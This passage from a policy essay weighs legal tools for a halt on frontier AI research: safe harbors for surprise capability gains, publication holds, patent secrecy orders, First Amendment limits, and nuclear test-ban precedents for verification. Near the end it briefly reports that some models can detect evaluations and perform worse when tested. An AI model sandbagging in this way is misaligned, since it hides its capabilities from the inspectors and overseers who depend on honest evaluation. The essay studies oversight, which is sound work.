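With a 20% chance of rejection, the researcher can expect to pay $1 million in fines after reporting, so reporting is worthwhile only if its other costs are no more than $1.5 million. If the chance of rejection is above 50%, the researcher won't report even if there are no other costs. A safe harbor therefore encourages reporting only if a claim is less likely to be rejected than a hidden crossing is to be discovered. This is a strong argument against a vague objective test. If honest researchers can't tell whether a court will find their estimates reasonable, they have the same reason to keep quiet as dishonest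 ones.

A laboratory that values the method at $20 million needs a bigger incentive to report, because it has a 50% chance of keeping the method if it hides the crossing. Reporting would become worthwhile only if the penalty for a hidden crossing were at least $20 million.

0.5 × $20 million − 0.5 × $20 million = 0

That is still less than the $30 million needed under strict liability, where the laboratory would also pay the $5 million fine for a crossing it reported.

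Waiving the fine for everyone who reports a crossing would also remove the reason to avoid risky experiments. Strict liability led the laboratory in the earlier example to drop its 161 flagged plans. With a full waiver, it would run them all and report the 14 crossings. Legislators could avoid this by charging a reduced fine for reported crossings that don't qualify for the safe harbor. A fine of $2.4 million would be just below the expected cost of hiding a crossing, and the expected penalty for a flagged plan would still be far above the $60,000 that the plan is worth to the laboratory.

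14 ÷ 161 × $2.4 million ≈ $209,000

The laboratory would still drop its flagged plans but could run the unflagged ones without fear of a fine. The reduced fine would have to be lower if reporting cost the laboratory more than $100,000 in other ways.

### The advantage of not looking

The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that it can reward researchers for not finding out which experiments are risky. Suppose a laboratory keeps no records of past experiments and knows only that about 2% of experiments cross the threshold. It would honestly give every plan a 2% chance. If the safe harbor's limit were 3%, all 1,000 experiments in the example would qualify, including the 20 that cross the threshold. A laboratory that used the forecaster would identify the 161 riskier plans and lose protection for them.

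Setting the limit below the average rate reverses this incentive. With a 1% limit, a laboratory that knows only the average gets no protection, and it has to make forecasts to show that some of its plans are safer than average. The reviewing body would have to keep adjusting the limit as the average changed. If only 0.5% of experiments crossed the threshold, a laboratory that knew only the average would qualify again.

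Researchers could also avoid measuring the gain once the experiment had started. Under the doctrine of *willful blindness*, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The usual example is a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and avoids opening it. The doctrine might apply to the researcher in the stop-and-report example, whose optimizer gained more at each larger scale, if they then ran the largest test without a baseline. But the trend implied only about a two in three chance that the gain would exceed 1.5x, and a court might not consider that highly probable.

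The doctrine helps little at the planning stage, because even a flagged plan will probably stay below the threshold. The courier could also have opened the suitcase without committing a crime, whereas a researcher can be certain of the gain only by running the experiment.

A duty to forecast works better at that stage. The law could make protection conditional on a forecast from a standard language model, which the reviewing body's software would run on the code and the records of similar experiments. The researcher would state a probability too, and the law would use the higher of the two. Researchers could no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and they couldn't repeat the forecast until it gave a convenient answer. The forecast would also limit the damage from overconfidence. But it wouldn't reveal a secret pilot run, and it would still miss crossings like the six in the example.

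The reviewing body could also withdraw protection after repeated unexpected crossings, but a fixed limit would be unfair to large laboratories because they run more experiments. A laboratory that runs 200 unflagged experiments a year should expect 1.4 crossings.

200 × 6 ÷ 839 ≈ 1.4

If the laboratory lost protection after three surprise crossings in a year, it would have about a 17% chance of doing so in any given year, even with perfectly honest forecasts. A start-up with ten such experiments would have a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. The permitted number should therefore depend on how many experiments a laboratory runs and what probabilities it states. Anyone could still reset the count by founding a new company for each risky project. SB 1047 addressed a similar tactic by requiring courts to disregard corporate structures that developers had purposely and unreasonably designed to avoid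 liability. A research law could do the same and also keep a count of surprise crossings for each person who leads experiments.

With these measures together, a large laboratory with a long record would not benefit from carelessness. They would have much less effect on a researcher with one excellent idea, an unrecorded pilot run and no history of surprises. That researcher could estimate 0.5%, get an equally low standard forecast and report the crossing on time, and would probably be protected.

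### A result that still exists

Like a fine, a safe harbor leaves the dangerous result in existence. The two approaches differ only in how many crossings happen and how many the reviewing body hears about. Suppose half of the 839 unflagged experiments are worth $10,000 each to their laboratories, the other half are worth $60,000 each, and a crossing adds nothing to that value. Under strict liability, the expected fine of about $18,000 stops the less valuable half. The laboratories run the rest, hide any crossings and get caught half the time. With a safe harbor that makes reporting cheap enough, they run all 839 and report every crossing.

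| Average results, unflagged experiments only | Strict liability | Safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | 420 | 839 |
| Surprise crossings | 3 | 6 |
| Known to the reviewing body | 1.5 | 6 |
| Hidden | 1.5 | 0 |

The safe harbor doubles the number of discoveries from three to six, but the reviewing body learns of all of them. This is an improvement if officials can usually keep a reported method from spreading, because six known methods are then less dangerous than one or two hidden ones. If most methods leak within a few years anyway, three discoveries would be better than six.

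The comparison also assumes that laboratories have no use for what they find. If they value each crossing at $20 million and the penalty for hiding one stays at $5 million, they will run all 839 experiments and hide all six crossings, with or without a safe harbor. The reviewing body will then detect about three of them.

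## Publication holds after the result

A safe harbor can lead researchers to report more discoveries to the reviewing body, but this helps only if officials can keep the reported methods from spreading. A *publication hold* is meant to prevent that spread. Researchers may run any experiment, but if the measured gain exceeds 1.5x, they may not disclose the result until the reviewing body clears it.

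A hold needs no forecast, because it begins only when someone has measured the gain. In the example of 1,000 planned experiments, it would apply to all 20 crossings, including the six that the forecaster missed, provided the researchers reported them. The other 980 teams could run their experiments and publish without anyone's permission. But a hold can only limit how many people learn about a discovery, not prevent it.

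### From measurement to decision

A hold should begin with the first measured gain above 1.5x. If it began only when a team submitted a paper, the team could send drafts to colleagues for months before the hold applied. Some holds will be mistakes, since a single run can overstate the gain. Three fresh runs would correct most of these mistakes within days, and the hold could then end automatically.

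People also release training code without comparing it with anything, so there is no measured gain to trigger the hold. The law could require a measurement before anyone releases a new training method, but then a hobbyist who changed one line of an optimizer would have to run a benchmark before posting it.

After reporting the gain, the team would submit its draft paper and code, preferably by letting reviewers read them at the laboratory. The reviewers would ask whether the gain is real, how easily a reader could reproduce it and whether the method is already public. Meanwhile the team would have to keep quiet, and its silence could be revealing. For example, if a group known for its work on optimizers cancels a conference talk, competitors may guess why. Making every paper on training methods wait the same 30 days would hide the reason for the silence, but it would also delay many harmless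 papers.

The law needs a time limit for the hold and a rule for what happens if the limit passes without a decision. If researchers may then publish, an overworked reviewing body will let some dangerous methods out by accident. If the hold continues, officials can suppress any result by not answering. Temporary restrictions can also outlast their deadlines. In January 2012, influenza researchers began a planned 60-day pause on certain experiments on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals, and it lasted about a year.

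When the review ends, the reviewing body could release the result, order the authors to remove part of it, or keep all of it secret. Removing part works if the authors can separate the useful science from the instructions. A long paper might keep its theory and leave out the settings that make the method work. A one-line change to an optimizer can't be split this way. If the paper announced a 1.6x gain but left out the line, readers would still learn which kind of change is worth trying, and other scientists couldn't check the claim.

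### Code, weights and talks

A hold on papers alone would miss many of the ways a method spreads. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, for instance in public code repositories. A stranger might copy a new optimizer from such a repository before its author has measured its capability gain. Researchers would therefore have to keep their code private from the start, and Scher accepts that those in high-risk areas would have to change their habit of working semi-publicly.

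Talks, job interviews and messages to friends would also have to count as disclosure. So would pasting the code into another company's AI coding assistant.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, reveal some methods but not others. Anyone who receives the weights of a model with a new architecture also needs matching code, which shows the change. A new optimizer leaves much less trace in the weights. Even when the weights don't reveal the method, releasing them can spread the capability, because other developers can build on the model or train their own models on its answers. The test model from a run of 1e21 FLOP would be too weak for this to matter much. A sensible hold would cover weights that reveal the method, whatever the model's scale, and other weights only if the model was strong.

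### Secrecy orders on inventions

The United States has long had a hold of this kind for inventions. A patent application must explain an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, which could help a foreign military. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended wartime powers over such applications into peacetime (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes the procedure. If the head of an interested government agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a *secrecy order* and withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. As Nestor explains, the inventor and anyone else who knows the invention must keep it secret. Violators risk a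 fine, up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent application.

The mildest kind of order controls exports but lets people use the technical information as widely as possible. The strictest kind treats the information like any other classified material. A halt would need a different kind of order, since its supporters would want to stop people from using a method at home as well as abroad.

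The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes the Patent Office's counts. The figures below come from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

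The one-year limit rarely ends an order. In 2024, officials lifted 0.6% of the orders in force at some point that year.

40 ÷ (6,155 + 356) = 0.6%

Few inventors object to secrecy orders. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or permit some disclosure. Most orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors, who may not mind. Independent AI researchers probably would mind, and there could be many more of them. If laboratories ran 100,000 experiments a year and 2% crossed the threshold, the reviewing body would have 2,000 new holds to handle, more than five times the number of new secrecy orders in 2024.

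An inventor who objects is unlikely to succeed. The Patent Office forwards the petition to a defense agency, and the inventor may not know why the government considers the invention dangerous. The current list of sensitive topics is secret, but Nestor reports that the 1971 edition included solar generators and inflatable boats. A hold with a 1.5x threshold would be fairer in this respect, because the researcher would know exactly what had triggered it and could dispute the measurement.

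Inventors can claim compensation, but a House committee reported in 1980 that this right "appears more illusory than real". Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force over their secrecy order. They settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*.

The Damnjanovics also argued that the order had violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force replied that the order was no longer in force, so the injury was in the past, and the court dismissed the claim. When an inventor sues while an order is still in force, the government can have the case thrown out if it would expose state secrets. Nestor suggests letting inventors bring the free-speech claim after an order ends and improving the procedure for hearing cases while it is in force. A research law could include both measures from the start.

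Compensation would be harder to set for research than for patents. The laboratory in the earlier example valued its method at $20 million. If the government paid that much, it would be rewarding people for finding crossings. If it paid nothing, laboratories would have more reason to hide them. Repaying only the cost of the experiment would avoid rewarding crossings, but laboratories would still have more reason to hide them. University researchers may care more about credit than money. The reviewing body could give them a time-stamped certificate proving they were first, although this wouldn't help a doctoral student who needs a published paper this year.

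The patent system also has a large gap that a research law would have to close. Only people who apply for a patent go through the review. Others can publish their inventions without asking anyone, or keep them as trade secrets. Even applicants can disclose an invention publicly up to a year before filing, and Nestor argues that patent reforms that took effect in 2013 widened this exception. The invention may therefore already be public by the time the government considers a secrecy order.

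### What the discoverer can still do

A publication hold leaves the discoverer free to use the method, and some laboratories already hold papers voluntarily. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer research today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely.

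A legal hold would change little for a company with rules like these, which already keeps its best methods to itself while using them in its own models. The hold would mostly burden university groups, which depend on publishing.

The DeepMind reports also show how whoever controls a hold might misuse it. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that made its own models look weak. A government might likewise be tempted to suppress a paper showing that its halt was failing.

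If a hold didn't also restrict use, each laboratory could still progress by using its own unpublished methods. Suppose five laboratories share the 20 crossings in the example equally, each crossing gives exactly 1.5x, and nobody publishes. Each laboratory then has four new methods, which together give about 5.1x if their gains multiply fully.

1.5^4 ≈ 5.1

Even if the methods combined badly and gave only 3x, each laboratory would improve as much in a year as the whole field does on the trend that Scher and colleagues use. Supporters of a halt would therefore want to prohibit using the methods as well as publishing them.

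The draft agreement's approved-technique list could help enforce such a ban, because inspectors would already check the code of medium-sized runs for unlisted methods. As Scher acknowledges, these checks can't detect the use of a banned method in a secret data center. They also wouldn't cover small runs unless inspectors reviewed those too.

### Rediscovery

Other researchers may find the same method on their own. Suppose 20 other laboratories could use it, and each has the same chance of discovering it in any given year. If the discoverer publishes, all 21 laboratories have the method almost at once. If every discoverer keeps quiet, it spreads more slowly. For a 5% annual chance, the expected number after five years is

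1 + 20 × (1 − 0.95^5) ≈ 5.5

| Each laboratory's chance per year (illustrative) | Laboratories with the method after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 7 | 17.6 |

A hold on an obscure method could keep it from most laboratories for years, but a hold on an obvious next step would soon stop mattering because other laboratories would find it themselves. AI agents that run many more experiments would probably shorten the time before others find a method. The reviewing body might not know how long that will take. If several laboratories report the same method within a few months, it should probably end the hold, because the hold then protects little and leaves other laboratories to waste effort repeating the work.

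Withholding a result has worked before. In 1940, as Mark and Scher recount, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb voluntarily withheld several papers. One reported that graphite would be an excellent material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Had they read the American result, they might have corrected the error. AI researchers can repeat a small experiment far more easily, so a mistake like that is less likely to last.

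### Scher's pre-publication review

Scher includes a version of a publication hold among his 28 ways of verifying a halt. Organisations and researchers required to register their plans would also submit their results before publishing them, and the authorities would check, perhaps automatically, that the work was allowed. He cites the Invention Secrecy Act and the Atomic Energy Act's default secrecy for nuclear weapons data as precedents.

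An automated check should be easier after an experiment than before it, because a classifier can usually read the gain in the finished paper instead of forecasting it from a plan. Authors could understate the gain, but the reviewing body could discourage this by rerunning a random sample of experiments. At the typical cost of $127 per experiment in Wang and colleagues' records, rerunning 1,000 experiments would cost about $127,000 in computing.

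Scher's review would accompany a ban on research, so a paper reporting a 1.6x gain would be evidence against its authors unless a safe harbor protected them. If the law restricted only disclosure, doing the research would be legal, and the authors would risk less by coming forward.

Neither version would stop people who deliberately publish without permission. Scher expects that some opponents of a halt might do so for ideological reasons. Inspectors could find their papers by searching the public literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear research, but anyone else could read the method too.

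### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

In the United States, a hold would also face a serious constitutional objection. An official order that forbids speech before it takes place is a *prior restraint*, and courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and a general appeal to national security isn't enough.

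They take this test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The *New York Times* had obtained a study of the Vietnam War even though it was classified, so the government had to ask the courts to stop newspapers from publishing it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government. Nestor argues that a restraint on publication should be even harder to defend when a private person produced the information. She also thinks some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the test.

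The government did win an order in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A federal district court blocked a magazine article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, reasoning that freedom of speech can't require a risk to life itself. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter about the bomb's development, which made the order pointless. The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order had been lawful.

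A court would probably see less danger in a paper about a 1.6x gain, which equals about five months of progress on the threefold yearly trend.

12 × ln(1.6) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.1 months

The harm might be irreparable, since nobody can recall a published method. But it would be neither direct nor immediate, because someone would first have to use the method in a large training run, and the resulting model would have to be dangerous and either escape control or be obtained by someone who would misuse it. Mark and Scher expect a restraint on publication to survive only with hard evidence. They wrote in September 2025 that there was not yet demonstrated destruction from AI of the kind the government could cite for the bomb.

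Holds on small gains are hard to justify under this test because the danger comes from many gains together, while a court reviews one paper at a time. A researcher could truthfully say that their method alone won't produce superintelligence. The government would have a stronger case if it limited holds to very large gains, such as an advance as large as the transformer.

It would also have to explain the danger without revealing the method. Judges can hear evidence in closed session, but Mark and Scher report that officials often choose not to prosecute leaks because a trial might expose more secrets.

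### Bernstein and encryption code

Courts have considered whether a government can restrict the publication of an algorithm. In the 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed that his code was a form of speech.

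Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as not extending this protection to object code, which instructs a machine and isn't written for people to read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

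Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Model weights probably have no such protection, since people don't use them to explain ideas. This is a problem for a publication hold because the valuable discovery is usually in the algorithm, while the government could most easily restrict the weights.

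The government might argue that it wants to control what the code does, not the ideas it expresses. Courts have accepted this kind of argument for software that simulates nuclear reactions and for files for 3D-printing guns. The argument is weaker for a paper that describes a new optimizer in English, even though a competent programmer could turn the description into code in an afternoon.

A publication hold might be easier to impose on a result that an AI agent finds on its own. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would give an AI system its own right to speak. But they expect courts to protect people who use AI as a tool for expression, so an owner who wanted to publish the agent's result could still object to the hold.

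### Whether a short hold could survive

Mark and Scher think courts would be more tolerant of a licensing system, which delays speech while officials apply fixed rules. Such a system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government has to justify any refusal. They are writing about the approval of AI models before release, but a publication hold could use the same safeguards. For example, a hold could last 14 days, and by then the reviewing body would have to lift it or ask a judge in closed session to extend it. If it did neither, the researcher could publish.

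The 1.5x threshold would help with the first safeguard because it leaves officials little discretion. But a court might still treat the hold as a classic prior restraint, since the hold applies only to papers with particular content. Even if the court didn't, it would probably apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

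This test is easier to meet than the one from the Pentagon Papers case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher take this to mean that a future harm can be a compelling concern. They expect judges to find the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more convincing than the risk of losing control over AI.

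A hold short enough to survive in court may be too short for a halt. In an ordinary race between companies, a 1.6x gain loses most of its advantage after a six-month delay, because competitors make about as much progress by other means. During a halt, competitors are supposed to stop making progress, so the method would be almost as useful to them after six months as on the first day. The hold would have to last as long as the halt, which could be decades.

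Two weeks would still give officials time to confirm the gain and find out who knows the method. They could also ask the authors to keep the method secret voluntarily, as the physicists did in 1940. If the authors agreed, no court order would be necessary.

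## When a state's researcher crosses the line by surprise

A government that joins a halt makes promises to other governments about research it mostly doesn't do itself. Suppose a private laboratory in a member country forecasts a gain of 1.1x but measures 1.6x. Domestic law decides what happens to the researcher, but the other members will want to know whether the country has broken the agreement and whether it now has a method they lack.

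### Obligations of result and of conduct

Under an *obligation of result*, a state promises that something will or won't happen, and it breaks the promise if the outcome is wrong, however hard it tried. A builder who agrees to deliver a house has this kind of obligation. Under an *obligation of conduct*, a state promises to take due care to bring the outcome about, and it breaks the promise only if it fails to take that care. A doctor who agrees to treat a patient has this second kind.

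As Scher notes, the draft agreement requires that each government "prohibits and prevents" restricted research. Any government can prohibit research by passing a law, but "prevents" is ambiguous. It could mean that no crossing may ever occur or that the government must make a serious effort to stop crossings.

| What happened | "Prevents" as a result | "Prevents" as conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise crossing in a country with working controls | Breach | No breach |
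| Surprise crossing in a country with no reviewing office | Breach | Breach |
| No crossing, in a country with no reviewing office | No breach | Arguable |

If the agreement requires countries to prevent every gain over the limit, an unexpected gain puts a country in breach even if officials screened the plan and the researcher reported the gain within the hour. A country that ran the 839 unflagged experiments in the earlier example would expect six breaches a year. Its government would have a strong reason to help the laboratory hide them. The enforcement tools that Scher and colleagues list include sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting another country's development of superintelligence.

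If the agreement requires only due care, the same six surprises are not breaches. But other governments have to judge whether the care was adequate, and a government that wanted the gains could run a weak reviewing office and call the results accidents. A due-care standard still suits research better, because nobody can guarantee an outcome they can't forecast. The agreement could make the standard stricter by listing what due care involves, such as signed logs, a minimum number of inspectors and a deadline for declaring a crossing.

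The draft's ban on governments doing prohibited research themselves is easier to read as an obligation of result. An unexpected capability gain at a national laboratory could therefore be a breach even if the same gain at a company was not, unless "would" in Article VIII refers to the forecast gain.

Nuclear test bans combine the same duties. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 commits each state not to carry out any nuclear explosion and to "prohibit and prevent" explosions under its jurisdiction or control. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints the treaty and lists it as not in force. Governments run nuclear tests themselves, so they seldom need to ask how far they are responsible for someone else's experiment, but they have had to decide what to do about a test that turns out larger than planned.

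### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its text, published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library as *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), requires each country "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any larger test from 31 March 1976, and Article I makes no exception for accidents.

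Weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly, and both governments knew it. A US directive issued three weeks before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed said that the United States could accept up to two "unintended and slight breaches" a year. That October, Ambassador Walter Stoessel reached an oral understanding with the Soviet Union on what this meant. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Fred Iklé (1976), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that he had learned of the understanding only two months earlier. He called it "too loose", warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor, and asked for tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment.

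The White House kept the allowance. President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, listed the points that Stoessel should confirm with the Soviets:

- Both countries would make every effort to comply fully.
- Uncertainty in predicting yields might cause slight, unintended breaches of the limit.
- One or two such breaches a year would not count as a violation.
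- They would still be a cause for concern, and either country could ask for consultations about them.

The United States would also review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to get around the treaty. Scowcroft told Stoessel not to name any size of breach that might be allowed, so "slight" was never defined numerically.

According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the understanding was a statement among the documents that accompanied the treaty to the Senate. It is not in the treaty's text, and is probably best seen as an agreed reading of the treaty, made public so that neither side could later deny it.

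The same White House memorandum let American designers aim for yields of up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields fall above and below the design yield equally often, half of the tests designed for 150 kilotons will exceed the limit, and four such tests in a year would, on average, use up an allowance of two breaches. These breaches would be unintended, but they should be expected. Scowcroft therefore asked for measures to make yields above the limit less likely.

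By 1977 the United States had added a safety margin, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977). The agency in charge of testing said it kept yields as far below the 150-kiloton limit as possible, partly by using diluted or substitute fuels. A special panel reviewed any design above 125 kilotons before the test. Scientists measured the yield promptly afterward, checked it against the chemistry of the debris, and investigated if it exceeded the limit.

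Governments under an effect-based rule could copy the review panel and the investigation, but not the margin, because researchers do not aim for a specific gain that they could lower.

### Disputes over Soviet yields

The allowance depended on both countries agreeing on how large each test had been. The United States estimated Soviet yields mainly from seismic waves recorded far away, and the strength of those waves depends on the rock and groundwater at the site as well as on the explosion. A State Department official, Philip Habib, told the senators that the United States couldn't be certain whether tests near 150 kilotons were above or below the limit. He thought the weight of evidence showed that the Soviet Union was complying. Officials were also reviewing their method of estimating yields. The committee asked whether earlier estimates had been too high, but the published record omits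 the government's answer.

Errors of this kind can use up the allowance even if no breach occurs. Suppose a country carries out ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and each foreign estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The other country will see about five apparent breaches on average, and has about a 95% chance of seeing more than two.

1 − (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 2^10 ≈ 0.95

Suspicion of Soviet motives made matters worse. Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, expected the Soviets to test up to the highest yield they thought they could get away with, and occasionally to go somewhat over 150 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviets of violating the treaty outright. The understanding never defined a slight breach, so it couldn't settle whether an estimate of, say, 170 kilotons was an acceptable accident or evidence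 of cheating.

Better measurement did more than the allowance to resolve the problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* describes joint experiments in which each country could assess the other's methods of measuring yield. A new protocol then let each side place sensors in the ground near any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. If a country planned too few tests of that size, the other could measure some of its largest tests below that yield instead, so a test with a low forecast could still be measured. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

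An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, because competent teams can disagree widely about the same optimizer's gain. But foreign inspectors who reran an experiment would see the method, whereas sensors near a nuclear test can measure its yield without revealing how the bomb works.

### An explosion ends but a method doesn't

A test that slightly exceeded the treaty's limit gave a state very little of what the treaty was meant to deny. If a test meant to yield 150 kilotons yielded 160, the extra energy was gone in an instant, and the designers kept only their measurements, which probably taught them little that a lawful test wouldn't have. Agnew told the senators that the treaty would have no appreciable effect on American defences in the near future unless the country needed new warheads with yields substantially above the limit.

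A training method that gives a 1.6x gain is worth about five months of progress and remains useful for every later run. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A researcher who crosses the line unintentionally could therefore produce a gain worth nearly as much as the whole American lead.

Unlike excess kilotons, capability gains also multiply. Two tolerated crossings of 1.6x each in one year would give a country a 2.56x gain if they combined fully, which is close to the field's ordinary annual pace.

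1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56

An allowance of two surprise crossings a year would also be too small for research. A country that expects six would stay within it in only about 6% of years. With an allowance of six and a 1.5x gain from each crossing, the country could gain about 11x in a year without violating the agreement.

1.5^6 ≈ 11.4

Methods combine less well than that in practice, but even a much smaller gain would defeat the purpose of a halt. The agreement could still follow the 1974 approach and not treat a country as a violator for an honest surprise, but it would need a separate rule to stop the country from using what it found.

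### Testing a claim of surprise

Other governments would usually learn of a crossing only if the country declared it. Seismometers abroad can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but a run of 1e21 FLOP leaves no comparable trace. The agreement should therefore require a declaration within a few days of the measurement, whereas the 1974 understanding provided only for consultations on request. A declaration made after a foreign intelligence service has started asking questions deserves much less trust. Even a prompt declaration doesn't prove honesty, because a government could pursue a large gain deliberately and then declare it on time as an accident.

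Pre-registration records would help if the government couldn't alter them, but it may control both the laboratory and the domestic register. Each country could therefore send the hash of every record to the other members before the run starts, so that after a declared crossing inspectors could check that the forecast really was 1.1x.

The other members could also look for patterns, as Scowcroft planned to do with nuclear tests. If a country's records imply six surprise crossings a year and it declares 15, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. With accurate forecasts and independent experiments, 15 or more would occur in about one year in 700. However, a country that hid most of its crossings would pass this check.

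Scher suggests looking for hidden progress in the models themselves. Under the draft agreement, limits on compute and research should keep capabilities from rising. If outside evaluators find that a country's new models are better than expected, someone may be doing restricted research or using too much compute. This method could work even when inspectors see little of how developers build their models, but the evaluators must be able to test the models, ideally before release, so it can't work for a model whose existence is secret.

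Suppose a country declares a method that gives a 1.6x gain and promises not to use it. A year later, it trains a model with 6e23 FLOP that performs as well as an older one trained with 1e24, a gain of about 1.67x. The developers may have used the forbidden method, but they could also have combined two lawful improvements of 1.3x each.

1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69

Scher warns that researchers still can't reliably predict how the inputs to AI development affect a model's capabilities, and that some models can detect when they're being tested. Such a model might perform worse in an evaluation than in ordinary use. He concludes that a measured gain can show only that inspectors should investigate further. Finding no unexplained gain doesn't clear the country either, because the country may be saving the method for later.

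Further investigation would mean reading the training code and talking to the researchers. Many people would have to keep up a cover story that involves a whole laboratory, and Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter more here than a cash reward, since an employee whose own government is cheating can't safely report it at home. He also suggests having several employees from different divisions sign statements that no restricted work is under way, but he thinks this would fail against a highly competent violator.

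These steps can begin with questions rather than an accusation. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) describes a consultation and clarification stage in the 1996 treaty. States should use it whenever possible before requesting an on-site inspection, though they keep the right to request one at any time. An AI agreement could give a country that reports crossing the line by surprise a similar chance to answer questions before other governments treat it as a suspect. A short deadline would keep the country from using the talks to delay an inspection.

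### Share, seal or destroy

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a related problem with nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. A companion treaty of 1976 had to ensure that these explosions didn't provide military benefits that the 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests denied. Paul Warnke, who by then ran the arms control agency, told the senators that the negotiators had found no way to allow larger individual explosions without that risk, so they applied the same limit to peaceful ones. They didn't rely on a promise to ignore what engineers learned, and a promise not to benefit from a training method would be at least as hard to trust.

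Destroying the code and logs would be the simplest response, but other countries couldn't verify that every copy was gone, let alone that nobody remembered the method. It would also remove evidence that inspectors might need to decide whether the result was really a surprise.

*Sharing* the method with other members would remove the discoverer's advantage and leave a state with less to gain from a cover story. But the agreement exists to keep such methods out of use, and sharing would give every member a better starting point if the halt collapsed. If there were many members, sharing the method with all of them would be close to publishing it.

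*Sealing* the method keeps it from spreading, but it leaves one country's scientists with knowledge their rivals lack. That advantage would matter most if the agreement ended. The 1974 treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, the discovering country could start using its 1.6x method on the day it left.

Sealing under joint custody seems the best of these choices. The discovering country would keep the code on a secure computer that nobody could open without an official from another member. A few foreign inspectors would learn enough about the method to recognise it in later training code. They would then catch it when reviewing code for large monitored runs, though not in a secret data center. They might also pass what they learned to their own governments.

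If the method leaked anyway, members could lower the compute ceiling to cancel its effect. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to the ceiling after the agreement takes effect. For a method that gives a 1.6x gain at that scale, the ceiling would have to fall from 1e24 to 6.25e23 FLOP.

1e24 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25e23

Applying the cut to every member would be fairer than applying it only to the country that made the discovery, and a country penalized alone would have a reason not to declare its next surprise. A shared cut would still do nothing about runs in secret data centers, and each further leak would require another cut.

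## The devices compared on the same thousand experiments

A government could adopt several of these devices at once, and how well each one works depends on the others. The earlier example of 1,000 planned experiments allows a rough comparison. Of those experiments, 20 will produce gains above 1.5x, and the forecaster flags 161, including 14 of the 20. These figures and all the reporting rates below are illustrative.

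### Three regimes

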